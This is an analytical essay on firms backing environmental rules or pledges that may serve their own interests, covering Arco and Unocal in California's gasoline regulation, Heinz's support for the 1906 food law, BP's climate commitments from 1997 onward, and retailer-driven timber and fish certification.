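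Arco was the first company to sell reformulated gasoline. In September 1989 it introduced EC-1 Regular in southern California for older cars and trucks without catalytic converters. A year later it replaced its high-octane gasoline with EC-Premium at more than 700 stations. Oil & Gas Journal's *Arco Selling Second Reformulated Gasoline* (1990) reported that in laboratory tests EC-Premium produced 28 percent less carbon monoxide and 21 percent fewer exhaust hydrocarbons than ordinary premium. Arco shared its results with regulators. Boekhaus, DeJovine and colleagues described the changes to the fuel in an engineering paper, *Reformulated Gasoline for California* (1991), including less benzene and the addition of MTBE, a compound that contains oxygen.

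It is unclear how much profit Arco gave up. Its chairman, Lodwrick Cook, hoped that EC-Premium would significantly increase the company's 15 percent share of the region's premium market. Arco also asked the local air-quality agency for emission credits, which it planned to use to expand its refinery. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Briefs* (1991) reported in June that Arco had withdrawn the request after environmental groups objected that it would cancel out the fuel's benefits.

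In July 1991 Arco announced a stricter formula, EC-X. Cook said its environmental performance "should become the standard for all gasolines sold in California." According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Arco Claims Advance in Gasoline Formula* (1991), Arco expected EC-X to cost about 16 cents a gallon more to make than conventional gasoline. It put the extra cost of M85, a fuel that is 85 percent methanol, at 25 to 40 cents.

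Arco had tested EC-X on ten cars but was not selling it. Denicolò cites its development as a real example of his signaling model, but the firm in that model gives up profit by using the clean technology before any rule exists. Arco may have done that with EC-1 and EC-Premium, but with EC-X it offered test results and a cost estimate. It had yet to take on the larger expense of making cleaner fuel in large quantities, which it said in February 1991 would require about $3 billion of refinery changes over four to five years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Arco Cites S. California Clean Air Milestone* (1991).

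### From Arco's formula to the state's rules

California would probably have regulated gasoline without Arco. In 1988 the legislature told the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, to cut smog-forming organic gases from vehicles by at least 55 percent by the end of 2000. The law named fuel standards as one way to do this.

Arco had more influence on what the rules contained. The fullest account is Unocal's *Respondent's Proposed Findings of Fact* (2004), which the company wrote to defend itself against the FTC. Unocal wanted to show that the board had taken its ideas from Arco, but it relied on the board's documents and on sworn testimony. In August 1989 the board's chairwoman praised Arco's work as the direction of future regulation. By November, the board's staff planned to propose that all gasoline sold in the state have properties similar to Arco's. In 1991 they discussed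 EC-X as a "foundation" for the new rules. George Babikian, an Arco executive, told the board EC-X was "very close" to the staff's October proposal.

The California Air Resources Board approved the rules at a hearing on November 21 and 22, 1991. They limited eight properties of gasoline, which the board's *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* lists as follows:

| Property | Limit for gasoline leaving a refinery | Limit for any gasoline on sale |
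|---|---|---|
| Vapor pressure, in summer | 7.0 pounds per square inch | 7.0 pounds per square inch |
| Sulfur | 40 parts per million | 80 parts per million |
| Benzene | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Aromatic hydrocarbons | 25% | 30% |
| Olefins | 6% | 10% |
| T90 (temperature at which 90% of the fuel has evaporated) | 300°F | 330°F |
| T50 (temperature at which half has evaporated) | 210°F | 220°F |
| Oxygen | 1.8% to 2.2% | At most 2.7%; at least 1.8% in winter |

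Refiners could also meet several of the limits on average, but the targets were then stricter. According to Unocal, EC-X met every requirement except the one for oxygen. The refinery limits took effect on March 1, 1996, and the limits for gasoline on sale took effect a month later.

Carmakers, including General Motors and Toyota, strongly supported the rules because cleaner gasoline would help them meet the state's tailpipe standards. Among oil companies, only Arco endorsed them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Hits California Reformulation Move* (1991). The refiners' trade group, the Western States Petroleum Association, predicted that gasoline would cost 23 cents more a gallon and that California would lose over 80,000 jobs. Texaco's chief executive said the fuel would reduce smog by only 1 to 2 percent beyond what federal rules would achieve. The California Air Resources Board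 (1991) expected the new gasoline to be 30 to 40 percent less smog-forming than existing grades, at an extra cost of about 12 to 17 cents a gallon.

### Did Arco have a cost advantage?

Arco would normally have gained from raising its rivals' costs only if it could make the new gasoline more cheaply than they could. The public estimates don't show whether it could. Arco's estimate of 16 cents for EC-X was near the top of the board's range for the industry, which suggests it had no advantage. If the trade association's estimate of 23 cents was right, Arco was 7 cents below the average. But the association had a reason to exaggerate the cost and Arco had a reason to understate it, and the final rules differed slightly from EC-X.

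Unocal argued that the board had based its cost analysis on information from six refiners, only two of which had provided actual capital and operating costs. Analysts at the investment bank Salomon Brothers said that nobody could precisely measure the effect on individual companies, but they found that Arco and Unocal were the most exposed to changes in California refining and marketing profits.

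The best evidence that Arco had an advantage concerns MTBE, which refiners could use to meet the oxygen requirement. Unocal described Arco as the largest producer of MTBE. Unocal made none, so it would have had to build an expensive plant or buy MTBE on unfavorable terms. But the state's oxygen rule probably added less to Arco's advantage than this suggests, because federal law was going to require oxygen in gasoline in the smoggiest areas from 1995, and the board expected those areas to account for most of the gasoline sold in California.

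Denicolò cites a 2005 case study by Brown, who found that the industry became more concentrated after the rules and took this as a sign that Arco may have benefited. But concentration can also rise because small refiners close, even if Arco gains nothing. The board thought closures were likely, since small refiners had higher costs per gallon and trouble borrowing. It gave them two more years to meet the limits on sulfur, olefins, T50 and T90. Large refiners in general may have gained from the small ones' difficulties, but that doesn't explain why Arco supported the rules and other large refiners fought them.

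Pump prices rose sharply when the new gasoline arrived in spring 1996. Refiners may have charged drivers more than the fuel cost to make, at least for a while. A judge rejected a claim that refiners had colluded to raise prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Study reveals causes of 1996 CARB RFG price spike* (1998). The price rise does not show that Arco did better than its rivals, because we don't have its costs and profits for those months.

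### Unocal's research and its patent

Unocal began testing how gasoline's properties affected emissions in January 1990, first with one car and then with ten. It applied for a patent that December. On June 20, 1991, its scientists presented their results to the board's staff, emphasizing the importance of T50. On July 1 Unocal sent the staff the equations behind the results and asked them to keep the equations confidential because they might give the company a competitive advantage. On August 27 it wrote that its data were now "non-proprietary" and available to anyone, but did not mention the patent application.

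The board published Unocal's equations that October to support its proposed rules. The FTC alleged that Unocal then amended its application in March 1992 to match the adopted rules more closely. The patent office granted the patent in February 1994, but Unocal did not announce it until January 1995. By then refiners had spent billions of dollars preparing to make the new gasoline.

Six refiners, including Arco, sued to have Unocal's patent struck down. They argued that such fuels were already known and that Unocal had concealed its application while helping to set the standards (Strozier, 1996, *Unocals patent of gasoline formulas is complex*). They lost, and a jury awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon sold from March through July 1996. An appeals court upheld the award in 2000, and the refiners paid $91 million, including costs and legal fees. An industry economist told Oil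 & Gas Journal (*Patent worries*, 2000) that the royalty was 100 to 200 times larger than any the oil industry had seen. Unocal offered a rate of 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon to refiners that did not fight it in court.

In March 2003 the FTC accused Unocal of gaining monopoly power by deceiving the board and other refiners. Unocal replied that it had never wanted the rule. It had asked the board to let refiners sell any blend that a mathematical model predicted would be clean enough, and had testified that it saw no need for a T50 limit. It also said that its August letter released only data, not patent rights. Peter Venturini of the board's staff testified that when he received the letter, it "did not occur" to him that it had anything to do with patents. Unocal cited this to show that it had not promised free use of its invention. The testimony also fits the FTC's complaint that the board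 wrote the rules without knowing a royalty might follow.

The evidence that Unocal concealed its patent application is stronger than the evidence that it steered the board toward T50. Toyota had urged the board to regulate T50 in autumn 1990, months before Unocal met the staff, and General Motors later recommended a limit of 200°F. Unocal's scientists had told their managers that licensing the research could bring in $114 million a year, though they later testified that they had made the figure up. In October 1990, management chose to argue against fixed formulas. But the board used two of Unocal's graphs to justify the T50 limit publicly, and FTC lawyers maintained that the research was the basis for the limit.

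No court or agency resolved the question. In November 2003, an administrative judge dismissed the case because antitrust law generally does not restrict attempts to influence government (FTC, 2003). The full commission reversed him in July 2004 without ruling on whether the allegations were true. A trial ended in January 2005, but Chevron agreed to buy Unocal before the judge ruled. That June, the FTC settled both the case and its objections to the purchase. The companies had to stop enforcing the patents and give them to the public, but they admitted no violation and did not have to refund the royalties Unocal had collected.

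The FTC later estimated that the settlement saved California drivers about $500 million a year. That is close to what they might have paid if Unocal had charged the full 5.75 cents on all summer gasoline. But Unocal had forecast license revenue of up to $150 million a year, so the saving may have been much smaller.

### Heinz and the 1906 food law

Eighty-five years before Arco, the food company H.J. Heinz also supported a law that might hurt its competitors. Many American ketchup makers used sodium benzoate, a cheap preservative. Heinz used riper tomatoes and more vinegar and sugar to make a ketchup that kept without benzoate, and advertised the difference. It also supported the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to use the new law to ban benzoate, which would have forced Heinz's competitors to change their recipes.

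The federal government never banned benzoate. The act prohibited harmful additives without naming it, and manufacturers that used it appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt. He appointed a board of scientists, led by the chemist Ira Remsen, which concluded in 1909 that small amounts were harmless. The department then allowed benzoate in food if the label disclosed it. Indiana prohibited it under state law, but American food companies may still use it in small amounts. Heinz got the general law it had supported but not the national ban that would have raised its rivals' costs most.

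### Signs of a self-serving rule

A regulator can account for a company's self-interest more easily if it knows what the company stands to gain. Everyone at the 1991 hearing knew that Arco was promoting its own formula. The board's staff were less open about how closely they had followed Arco's formula, and their executive officer later acknowledged that saying so would have drawn criticism. Nobody outside Unocal knew about its patent application. Unocal argued that the board had never asked for such information and that other refiners had not volunteered theirs either.

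A research group of 14 oil companies, including Unocal, and three carmakers had tried to prevent this problem. Its members agreed not to seek patents on the group's work except to keep the results free for everyone, but they could still do independent research. Unocal presented its findings to the group in September 1991, and the FTC and Unocal disagreed about whether doing so made the findings part of the group's work. A regulator could avoid such a dispute by asking every company that submits evidence to list its relevant patents and applications and state what it would charge for them.

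It also matters who would pay for the rule. Arco expected its proposed standard to raise its own costs by 16 cents a gallon. Heinz already made ketchup without benzoate, so a ban would have cost it little. Unocal sold its West Coast refineries in March 1997, after which it could collect royalties on California gasoline without producing gasoline there itself. Unocal's own economic expert testified that drivers would pay 90 percent of any royalty through higher prices. A company that is willing to bear some of a rule's cost has a reason to keep the rule affordable, though this does not prove that its motives are good, because its rivals may have to bear more.

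A rule can require a result, such as low emissions, or a particular method. A company with a favored product has more to gain from a rule about methods. California's limits on the contents of gasoline favored refiners whose fuel was already close to those limits. The board had a practical reason for limiting contents, because inspectors could test gasoline anywhere between the refinery and the pump. It also let refiners sell a different blend if tests on at least 20 vehicles showed that it was equally clean, and in 1994 it added a mathematical model as a cheaper way to show this.

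Unocal had campaigned for such a model, partly because it hoped to avoid buying MTBE and save "a lot of money." So a company can also have a selfish reason to prefer a rule about results. The model did not free refiners from Unocal's patent, which covered particular blends of gasoline regardless of how a refiner showed that they complied. In 2000 most refiners could adjust their regular gasoline to avoid the patent, but they found this harder with premium.

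## BP's 1997 break with the oil industry

BP's chief executive, John Browne, called for action on climate change in 1997. Unlike Arco, which already sold a cleaner gasoline when it asked California for stricter rules, BP had no comparable product to sell in place of oil. BP then cut the emissions from its own operations quickly and, by its own account, at no net cost. Few of its rivals went as far, and BP later dropped its most ambitious climate targets.

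### What BP promised

Browne spoke at Stanford University on May 19, 1997, seven months before governments agreed in Kyoto on the first binding limits on greenhouse gases. In a version of the speech published three weeks later, *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says* (Browne, 1997), he accepted that leading scientists had reached "an effective consensus" that humans were influencing the climate. He thought companies should consider policy once they could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

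He did not propose giving up oil. He called sudden, drastic limits on carbon "surely wrong" and expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million within ten years. He said BP would control its own emissions, pay for research, invest in solar power, support projects such as forest conservation and take part in the policy debate. He also said that market-based measures would probably work better than regulation alone, although The Ecologist's *When a BP boss finally called for action on climate change* describes him as endorsing immediate government regulation.

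The speech contained no numerical target. Browne announced one at Yale in September 1998, promising to cut BP's greenhouse gas emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, as The Independent reported. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group that had helped BP plan the cut, pointed out in *EDF Praises BP'S Commitment To Cutting Greenhouse Pollutants* that this was twice the cut that industrialized countries as a whole had agreed to in Kyoto.

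The target left out emissions from the fuel BP sold. By Browne's 1997 figures, the company's operations emitted about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and customers' use of its products brought the total to about 95 million. Cutting operational emissions by a tenth would therefore reduce the total by only about 1 percent, and BP could meet its target while selling more oil.

### Emissions trading inside BP

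BP limited each business unit's emissions by giving it a set number of allowances. A unit that emitted less than its limit could sell its spare allowances to one that emitted more. The company-wide total of allowances fell by 2 percent a year, and managers' pay depended partly on whether their units met their limits. Twelve units tested the system from 1998, and the whole company joined in January 2000.

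The units did not pay each other. According to Nicholls, in *Oil firms learn trading lessons*, BP recorded the trades in shadow accounts because it feared that tax authorities would see payments between countries as a way of shifting profits. The average price was $7.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2000 and $36 in 2001, when units wrongly expected a shortage. Rosenzweig, Varilek and colleagues (2002), in *The Emerging International Greenhouse Gas Market*, found that companies trading with one another for real money had paid between $0.60 and $3.50. That price was kept down because buyers had no guarantee that a government would ever recognize what they bought, but BP's $36 is still a poor guide to what cutting emissions cost.

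BP's climate change manager, Mark Akhurst, said the company would have taken longer to meet its target without trading. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, interviewed managers and traders and found that the system worked mainly by drawing attention to cuts that saved money. Price incentives mattered less, because BP let the market operate only until the cost exceeded what it would tolerate.

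### How BP met the target early

In March 2002, BP's *Speech by Chief Executive* (2002) announced that the company had met its target eight years early and at no net cost. A BP slide in EPA's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) gives emissions of 90 million tonnes in 1990, 95 million in 1998 and 81 million in 2001. BP had therefore cut its emissions by 10 percent from the 1990 baseline and by about 15 percent since making the promise. (Browne's 9 million tonnes of carbon equals only about 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The later figures are higher largely because BP had since taken over two American oil companies, Amoco and Arco.)

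BP made some of the cuts by wasting less gas. Oil companies often burn unwanted gas (flaring) or release it unburned (venting). *Carbon Dioxide Mitigation*, a chapter by Thomas, a BP employee, describes an offshore unit that found it was burning more salable gas than it had realized. Capturing the gas would reduce emissions by more than 2 million tonnes a year and bring in substantial revenue. Another operation replaced its gas-driven valves and had an extra 5 million cubic feet of gas a day to sell. At the conversion rate then in use, venting that much methane was equivalent to emitting roughly 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

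Together these two projects equalled about a fifth of the 14-million-tonne drop between 1998 and 2001, although the offshore unit was still finishing its work when Thomas wrote. BP's announcement does not break down the total, so the full share from flaring and venting is unclear. Thomas also credits better energy efficiency with a cut of more than 5 percent in two years. He says emission-reduction projects had to compete with BP's other investments and earn a good return.

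By that description, BP gave up little profit to meet its target, so most of the cut was not self-restraint. *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?* (van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies, 2001) quotes a stricter test from Brian Flannery of ExxonMobil. He wanted to see whether a competitor would turn down a profitable project because of its emissions, or spend heavily on an unprofitable one to reduce them, and he had seen too few examples of either. Flannery worked for BP's main opponent on climate policy, but his test was fair. BP's best example was probably the $100 million it was spending to capture fumes at a Scottish oil terminal, which no law required, although that project began before BP had a climate target and mainly dealt with other pollutants.

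BP next promised to hold its net emissions steady, a harder goal because it planned to increase oil and gas output by 5.5 percent a year until 2005. Without further action, that growth would have added about 50 million tonnes to its annual emissions by 2012. About half of the saving would come from efficiency and much of the rest from credits for selling cleaner products, under rules that governments had yet to write. In 2004 emissions rose by 1.7 million tonnes, to 85.1 million, which BP blamed on its expansion (The Independent's *Green image dented by rise in emissions*). The slide shows that BP retired the target in 2008, the year after Browne resigned. Emissions were down to 61.8 million tonnes by 2012, but BP had sold many assets to pay for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and the emissions from those assets passed to the buyers.

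### How other oil companies responded

Browne told Eva Dienel in 2016 that the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, had described him as having "left the church." The Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*, published the week of the speech, attributes a similar remark to an unnamed industry figure. The institute's public response was milder, with its executive vice president, William O'Keefe, treating the speech as nothing unusual and saying the effects of rising emissions were still highly uncertain. BP stayed in the institute but barred it from using BP's dues to oppose climate action.

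BP left the Global Climate Coalition, the main business lobby against binding emission limits, but sources disagree about when. Van den Hove and colleagues give 1996, while The Ecologist says BP withdrew just after the speech. Browne told Dienel that BP had to "uncouple" itself from some lobby groups before making its announcement, which supports the earlier date. Shell left in 1997 or 1998. Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* puts Shell's departure a year before BP's, so the order is not completely certain either.

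The largest group of departures came more than two years after the speech, when Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and the electric utility Southern Company left between December 1999 and March 2000. The coalition then had no carmakers and only two oil producers, according to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*. Environmental groups had been campaigning against the coalition's members, and its director blamed those groups for Ford's decision (The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*). Texaco denied that it fundamentally disagreed with the coalition, so it probably had not adopted BP's position.

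The Ecologist says Browne's speech eventually ensured the coalition's end. BP's departure probably made it easier for others to leave, but the coalition had also largely achieved its aim. It helped win a 95–0 Senate vote in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from limits. It shut down, saying it had succeeded, after President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto agreement in 2001.

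Shell came closest to copying BP. It adopted the same 10 percent target with an earlier deadline of 2002, and ran an internal trading system that covered about 30 percent of its emissions. It also announced a $500 million investment in renewable energy. But Shell had its own reasons to repair its reputation, because in the mid-1990s it had faced public anger over its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil-storage platform and over its role in Nigeria.

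The French company Elf said in November 1997 that it was ready to cut emissions by 15 percent by 2010, but only if every country committed to the same. The company that absorbed Elf did not keep the target. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, urged developing countries in October 1997 to resist climate policies that could "strangle economic growth." Exxon later acknowledged that climate change might be a long-term risk but continued to oppose mandatory limits. By March 2002 eight companies had set emission targets in a partnership with the Environmental Defense Fund, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*. Only three, BP, Shell and the Canadian company Suncor, were oil companies.

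### Did BP shape British and European law?

Emissions trading existed before BP adopted it. Browne said in 1997 that BP would model its system on the American market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Rosenzweig and colleagues trace greenhouse gas trading to the same market and to the United Nations climate talks. The Kyoto agreement already provided for trading between countries when BP began its pilot.

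Britain opened a voluntary emissions trading scheme in April 2002, and Process Engineering's *Market forces* lists BP as a founder member. The European Union started a mandatory scheme in 2005, covering about 11,500 industrial sites, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The European scheme at first covered only carbon dioxide, while BP's own scheme had also covered methane.

The oil companies' experience may have affected the details of these schemes and the politics around them. Shell's vice president for climate change, David Hone, told Nicholls that its trial had given it "a seat at the table" in Britain and the rest of Europe. In the European debate, environmentalists cited Shell's support for mandatory trading, and a Shell manager was due to chair a committee advising the British government. The evidence for BP's influence is thinner. BP shared what it had learned, including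 that setting limits one year at a time discouraged large investments. The European scheme set limits for several years at a time, but governments had another reason to do this, because their Kyoto targets covered a five-year period.

BP's results were also weak evidence about the cost of a strict law. The company could cut emissions by 10 percent at no net cost because it had been wasting energy and gas, so its results did not show what a refinery would have to spend on further cuts once it had stopped the waste.

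### Renewable energy and oil

Kirsty Hamilton of Greenpeace compared BP's spending of $20 million a year on solar power with more than $4 billion on finding and producing oil and gas in 1998, a ratio of about half of 1 percent. The Ecologist reports that BP announced a $1 billion investment in solar, but in 1997 the Los Angeles Times described $1 billion as a goal for solar sales within a decade. BP did become a large solar company for the time, with 17 percent of the world market in 2002, but it left the business in 2011.

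By 2021 BP was spending much more on alternatives. The shareholder group ACCR estimated that "transition" businesses received about 25 percent of BP's capital spending that year but produced only 4 percent of its earnings. That category includes convenience stores, so the share spent on renewable energy was smaller. New businesses often take years to earn much, but the gap helps explain why many shareholders preferred oil.

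### The production pledge and its reversal

In August 2020 BP, under a new chief executive, Bernard Looney, promised to cut its oil and gas production by 40 percent between 2019 and 2030. This went much further than Browne had, because BP would be giving up sales of its main product. But the pandemic had driven down oil prices, so the sacrifice looked smaller than it would have a few years earlier or later.

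Prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2023 BP reduced the planned cut from 40 to 25 percent. It also weakened its 2030 target for emissions from the fuel it sold, from a 35–40 percent cut to a 20–30 percent cut (Penson, 2023, *BP softens emissions goals in push for 'orderly' transition*). Argus Media reported that BP still raised its planned spending on transition businesses to $7–9 billion in 2030, around half of its capital budget.

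Looney resigned in September 2023. In February 2025, under his successor, Murray Auchincloss, BP abandoned the production cut and planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil and gas a day in 2030, instead of the roughly 1.5 million implied by the 2020 pledge. It raised annual oil and gas investment to about $10 billion and reduced transition investment to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. The activist fund Elliott had recently bought a stake in the company, and BP's shares had done worse than those of its main rivals.

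BP has made more lasting progress on its own operations. GreentechLead's *BP Sustainability Report 2025* puts operational emissions at 34.3 million tonnes in 2025, 37 percent below 2019 but slightly higher than in 2024 because new projects had started. BP's *Getting to net zero* states that the company is on track to end routine flaring by 2030. In 1997, Browne had set the goal of ending all flaring except in emergencies.

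### Why so few companies followed

DuPont could replace CFCs with more expensive chemicals of its own, but BP's solar panels could not replace oil in the same way. Browne estimated in 1997 that solar electricity cost about twice as much as conventional power even at peak demand, and described solar as an addition to oil and gas rather than a replacement.

BP also had no obvious cost advantage under a carbon law. Natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide than coal or oil when burned, made up over 40 percent of BP's output in 2002, but its largest rivals also sold a lot of gas. BP had a head start in emissions trading but gave it up by sharing what it learned. Its competitors therefore had little reason to fear that BP would profit from a law at their expense, and BP had less reason than Arco to campaign for a strict one.

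Companies that ignored BP also suffered little. When van den Hove and colleagues asked Flannery whether ExxonMobil's position on climate change was hurting its business, he answered "No." BP did benefit in some ways. Browne told Dienel that more high-quality graduates wanted to work there. BP's shares also rose twice as fast as ExxonMobil's over the next three years, according to The Ecologist, but BP was also buying other companies and cutting costs, so the speech may have had little to do with it.

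People who knew BP well disagreed about Browne's motives. Tom Burke, an environmentalist who advised him, thought the effort was genuine. Browne's political adviser Richard Ritchie thought he mainly wanted people to see BP as the greenest oil company, and pointed out that the company would never have moved all its resources out of oil and gas. Hermann Ott, a German climate policy researcher, suspected that BP was also preparing for future lawsuits, in which it could cite its early action in its defense.

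Browne told Murray (2022), in *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*, that most of his peers had found the speech "eminently ignorable." In hindsight, he would have called for targets with outside audits and said more clearly how much investment was needed. He would probably have welcomed more regulation, because a company can achieve only so much alone and shareholders may accuse a board of neglecting their interests if it goes beyond the law.

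He also believed that if the whole industry had listened to him in 1997, the world would have been on a path to limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius or less. Yet in the same interview he said that shutting down all the major oil companies would make little difference, because the OPEC countries would produce the oil instead. If he was right about OPEC, the industry could not have put the world on that path just by producing less. It would also have had to support laws and investments that reduced demand for oil.

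## Retailer pledges and the certification of timber and fish

In the 1990s several large buyers of wood and fish promised to buy only from well-managed sources. A sawmill that sells a third of its lumber to one retailer has more trouble ignoring that retailer than other oil companies had ignoring BP in 1997, because they did not sell to BP. The labels that grew out of the buyers' promises, together with rival labels, now cover about a tenth of the world's forests and almost a fifth of its wild marine catch.

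### How a buyer's pledge works

A buyer's pledge usually involves less self-restraint than a producer's, because it changes another company's behavior at little cost to the buyer. A chemical company that gives up CFCs stops selling a product, while a retailer that makes a pledge about wood keeps selling wood and adds a requirement to its contracts with suppliers. Suppose a sawmill earns $400,000 a year from one retailer's orders, and certification would cost it $100,000 a year. The mill will get certified to keep those orders, even if nobody pays more for its lumber.

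The retailer also has to check its suppliers' claims. Every supplier has a reason to call its wood sustainable, and the retailer can't easily inspect forests on several continents itself. The pledge therefore creates demand for independent inspectors, who need a common set of rules.

But a retailer can keep such a pledge without any change in how forests are managed. Suppose 20 percent of the world's wood already comes from forests that meet the standard, and retailers with pledges buy 10 percent of the world's wood. They can buy all of it from those forests while other buyers take the rest. Forest owners have to improve only when the pledges call for more certified wood than the forests already meeting the standard supply. The first suppliers to sign up will also tend to be those with the least to change.

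### B&Q and the Forest Stewardship Council

B&Q's pledge began when a newspaper asked how much tropical timber the company stocked and its marketing director, Bill Whiting, realized he did not know. A year later the company hired an environmental consultant, Alan Knight, with a budget of £500,000 a year, according to The Independent's *B&Q goes to root of its problems*. B&Q's products carried more than 25 labels meant to reassure customers about the forests they came from. According to the company's account in DIY International's *Selling wood, not forests* (2002), these labels were inadequate and only credible, independent certification would do.

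In 1991 the conservation group WWF called for all wood and wood products to come from sustainable sources by the end of 1995. Twenty-four British companies had taken up the challenge, according to *Speech by HRH The Prince of Wales at the WWF Timber Seminar*. B&Q was one of them. The trade journal TTJ reported that Alan Knight of B&Q was frustrated with environmental groups that wanted a blanket ban on tropical timber. WWF had advised him that boycotts did nothing to help tropical countries solve the problem.

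B&Q knew the source of all its wood by 1993. Its auditors visited the larger suppliers (BuildingGreen, 1994), and by 1995 it could say that all its sources were well managed. Its next goal, independent certification of all its timber by 1999, took much longer. About ten years after the company began this work, 70 percent of its relevant stock was certified by the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and 20 percent met a Finnish national standard, according to TTJ. B&Q needed more than 20 years to trace all its timber to proven responsible sources. Insight DIY's *B&Q becomes first retailer to source 100% responsibly sourced wood* reports that it was the first major British retailer to do so.

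The Rainforest Alliance and other groups were already working on certification when Knight proposed it. In 1990 WWF brought together 40 people in Washington, mostly from environmental groups and small timber companies, to plan a common system (Preferred by Nature, an organization that certifies forests). Governments then failed to agree on a way to stop deforestation at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and FSC UK presents the FSC as a response to that failure. Knight served on the FSC's interim board before about 200 people voted to establish it at its first assembly in Toronto in 1993. Environmental groups could have written the rules on their own, but without B&Q and the other buyers, forest owners would have had little reason to apply for the label.

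### Home Depot and its competitors

Home Depot acted only after protests. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot to stop buying old growth wood* records that in 1997 the company promised campaigners it would stop selling wood from old-growth forests but did not. Protests at its stores began in October 1998. In May 1999 a shareholder resolution asking it to phase out old-growth wood won 11 percent of the vote, according to Trillium Asset Management, which co-filed it. That August the chief executive, Arthur Blank, pledged to stop selling wood from endangered areas before 2003 and to give preference to certified wood.

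BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) estimated that Home Depot sold close to 10 percent of the world's lumber, and predicted that forestry companies everywhere would start competing over certification. Lowe's, the second-largest American home-improvement chain, followed in August 2000 with a policy that named the FSC as its preferred scheme (BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies* (2000)). By October, Menards and 84 Lumber had policies too, according to BuildingGreen's *84 Lumber Commits to Certified Lumber Policy* (2000), so four of the six largest chains had made some commitment within 14 months.

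Home Depot's example was probably only part of the reason Lowe's followed. Lowe's said that it had consulted environmental organizations, including the Rainforest Action Network, which led the campaign against Home Depot. Herrera's *RAN30*, the network's own history, describes that campaign as one of its first major attempts to drive old-growth products out of the market. Lowe's therefore had reason to expect the same treatment if it did nothing. Like the market leader's other competitors, it could avoid a campaign by acting early.

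The word "preference" made Home Depot's promise much easier to keep, because it let the company go on buying uncertified redwood while it waited for more certified supply. Critics quoted in Sprawl-Busters' *Home Depot's Old Promises Old Growth* pointed out that its only certified redwood producer could supply just 3 percent of what it needed in a year. A strict requirement would have forced Home Depot to drop most of its redwood or find forest owners willing to become certified.

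The policy had some effect. Home Depot moved more than 90 percent of its American cedar purchases to second- and third-growth forests, and shifted more than 80 percent of the tropical lauan wood in its doors to more sustainable sources, according to Sustainability Magazine's *How The Home Depot Became a Leader in Sustainable Forestry*. But 23 years after the pledge, the environmental group NRDC accused the company of having barely updated its policy since (*Home Depot*). When investors asked for a stronger policy, the board opposed them (NRDC's *Home Depot Investors Call for Major Forest Policy Renovation*).

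### The industry's own labels

Forest owners and paper companies could set up their own schemes to meet the retailers' demand for certificates without accepting the FSC's rules. The American paper and lumber industry created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognizes national schemes, including the SFI.

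When Home Depot made its pledge, David Ford of the Certified Forest Products Council said that only the FSC fitted the company's description of acceptable certification, because no other scheme combined economic and environmental criteria in the same way. Home Depot now accepts certificates from the FSC, the SFI and PEFC. Knight told TTJ that there was room for more than one scheme, although he thought a single label was best for business. Accepting several labels makes it easier for a retailer to stock its shelves, but it also lets suppliers choose the label with the weakest requirements.

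The industry's labels have certified more forest than the FSC has. PEFC covers 296 million hectares, a little over 7 percent of the world's forests (Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* (2026)). FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its own certified area at 171.4 million hectares, or about 4 percent. In Germany in 2024, PEFC covered 79.3 percent of woodland and the FSC 10.9 percent, according to the *Indicator* (2025) from the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency.

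Counting forests with both labels only once, Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area* found that 9.7 percent of the world's forests had at least one label. The share was already about 10 percent in 2019, so certification has hardly grown since, partly because both schemes suspended their Russian certificates after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Unilever, Walmart and the Marine Stewardship Council

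Unilever had a more direct interest in its pledge than B&Q did. It was one of the largest buyers of frozen fish, and stocks of cod, haddock and hake were collapsing, which it described as a challenge to its supply chain. In 1996 it promised to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005 and announced that it would set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) with WWF. The Independent reported that Unilever and WWF modeled the council on the FSC.

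The pledge depended on fisheries that Unilever did not own. The company sold its first MSC-certified whitefish, New Zealand hoki, only in 2001. Unilever's *Fishing for the Future II* (2003) states that more than a third of the company's fish came from sustainable sources at the end of 2002, and that the company expected to reach three-quarters by 2005, short of its target. Three of its important fisheries, including Alaska pollock, were not yet certified, so much of the fish counted as sustainable in 2002 had probably passed Unilever's own assessment rather than the MSC's.

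In 2004 Findus, another large European seafood brand, committed to selling MSC fish, according to MSC's *Our history*. In 2006 Walmart pledged to buy all its fresh and frozen fish from MSC-certified sources. Certified fish was no longer scarce by then, because Alaska pollock, the world's largest whitefish fishery, had been certified the year before. This made Walmart's pledge easier to keep than Unilever's had been ten years earlier.

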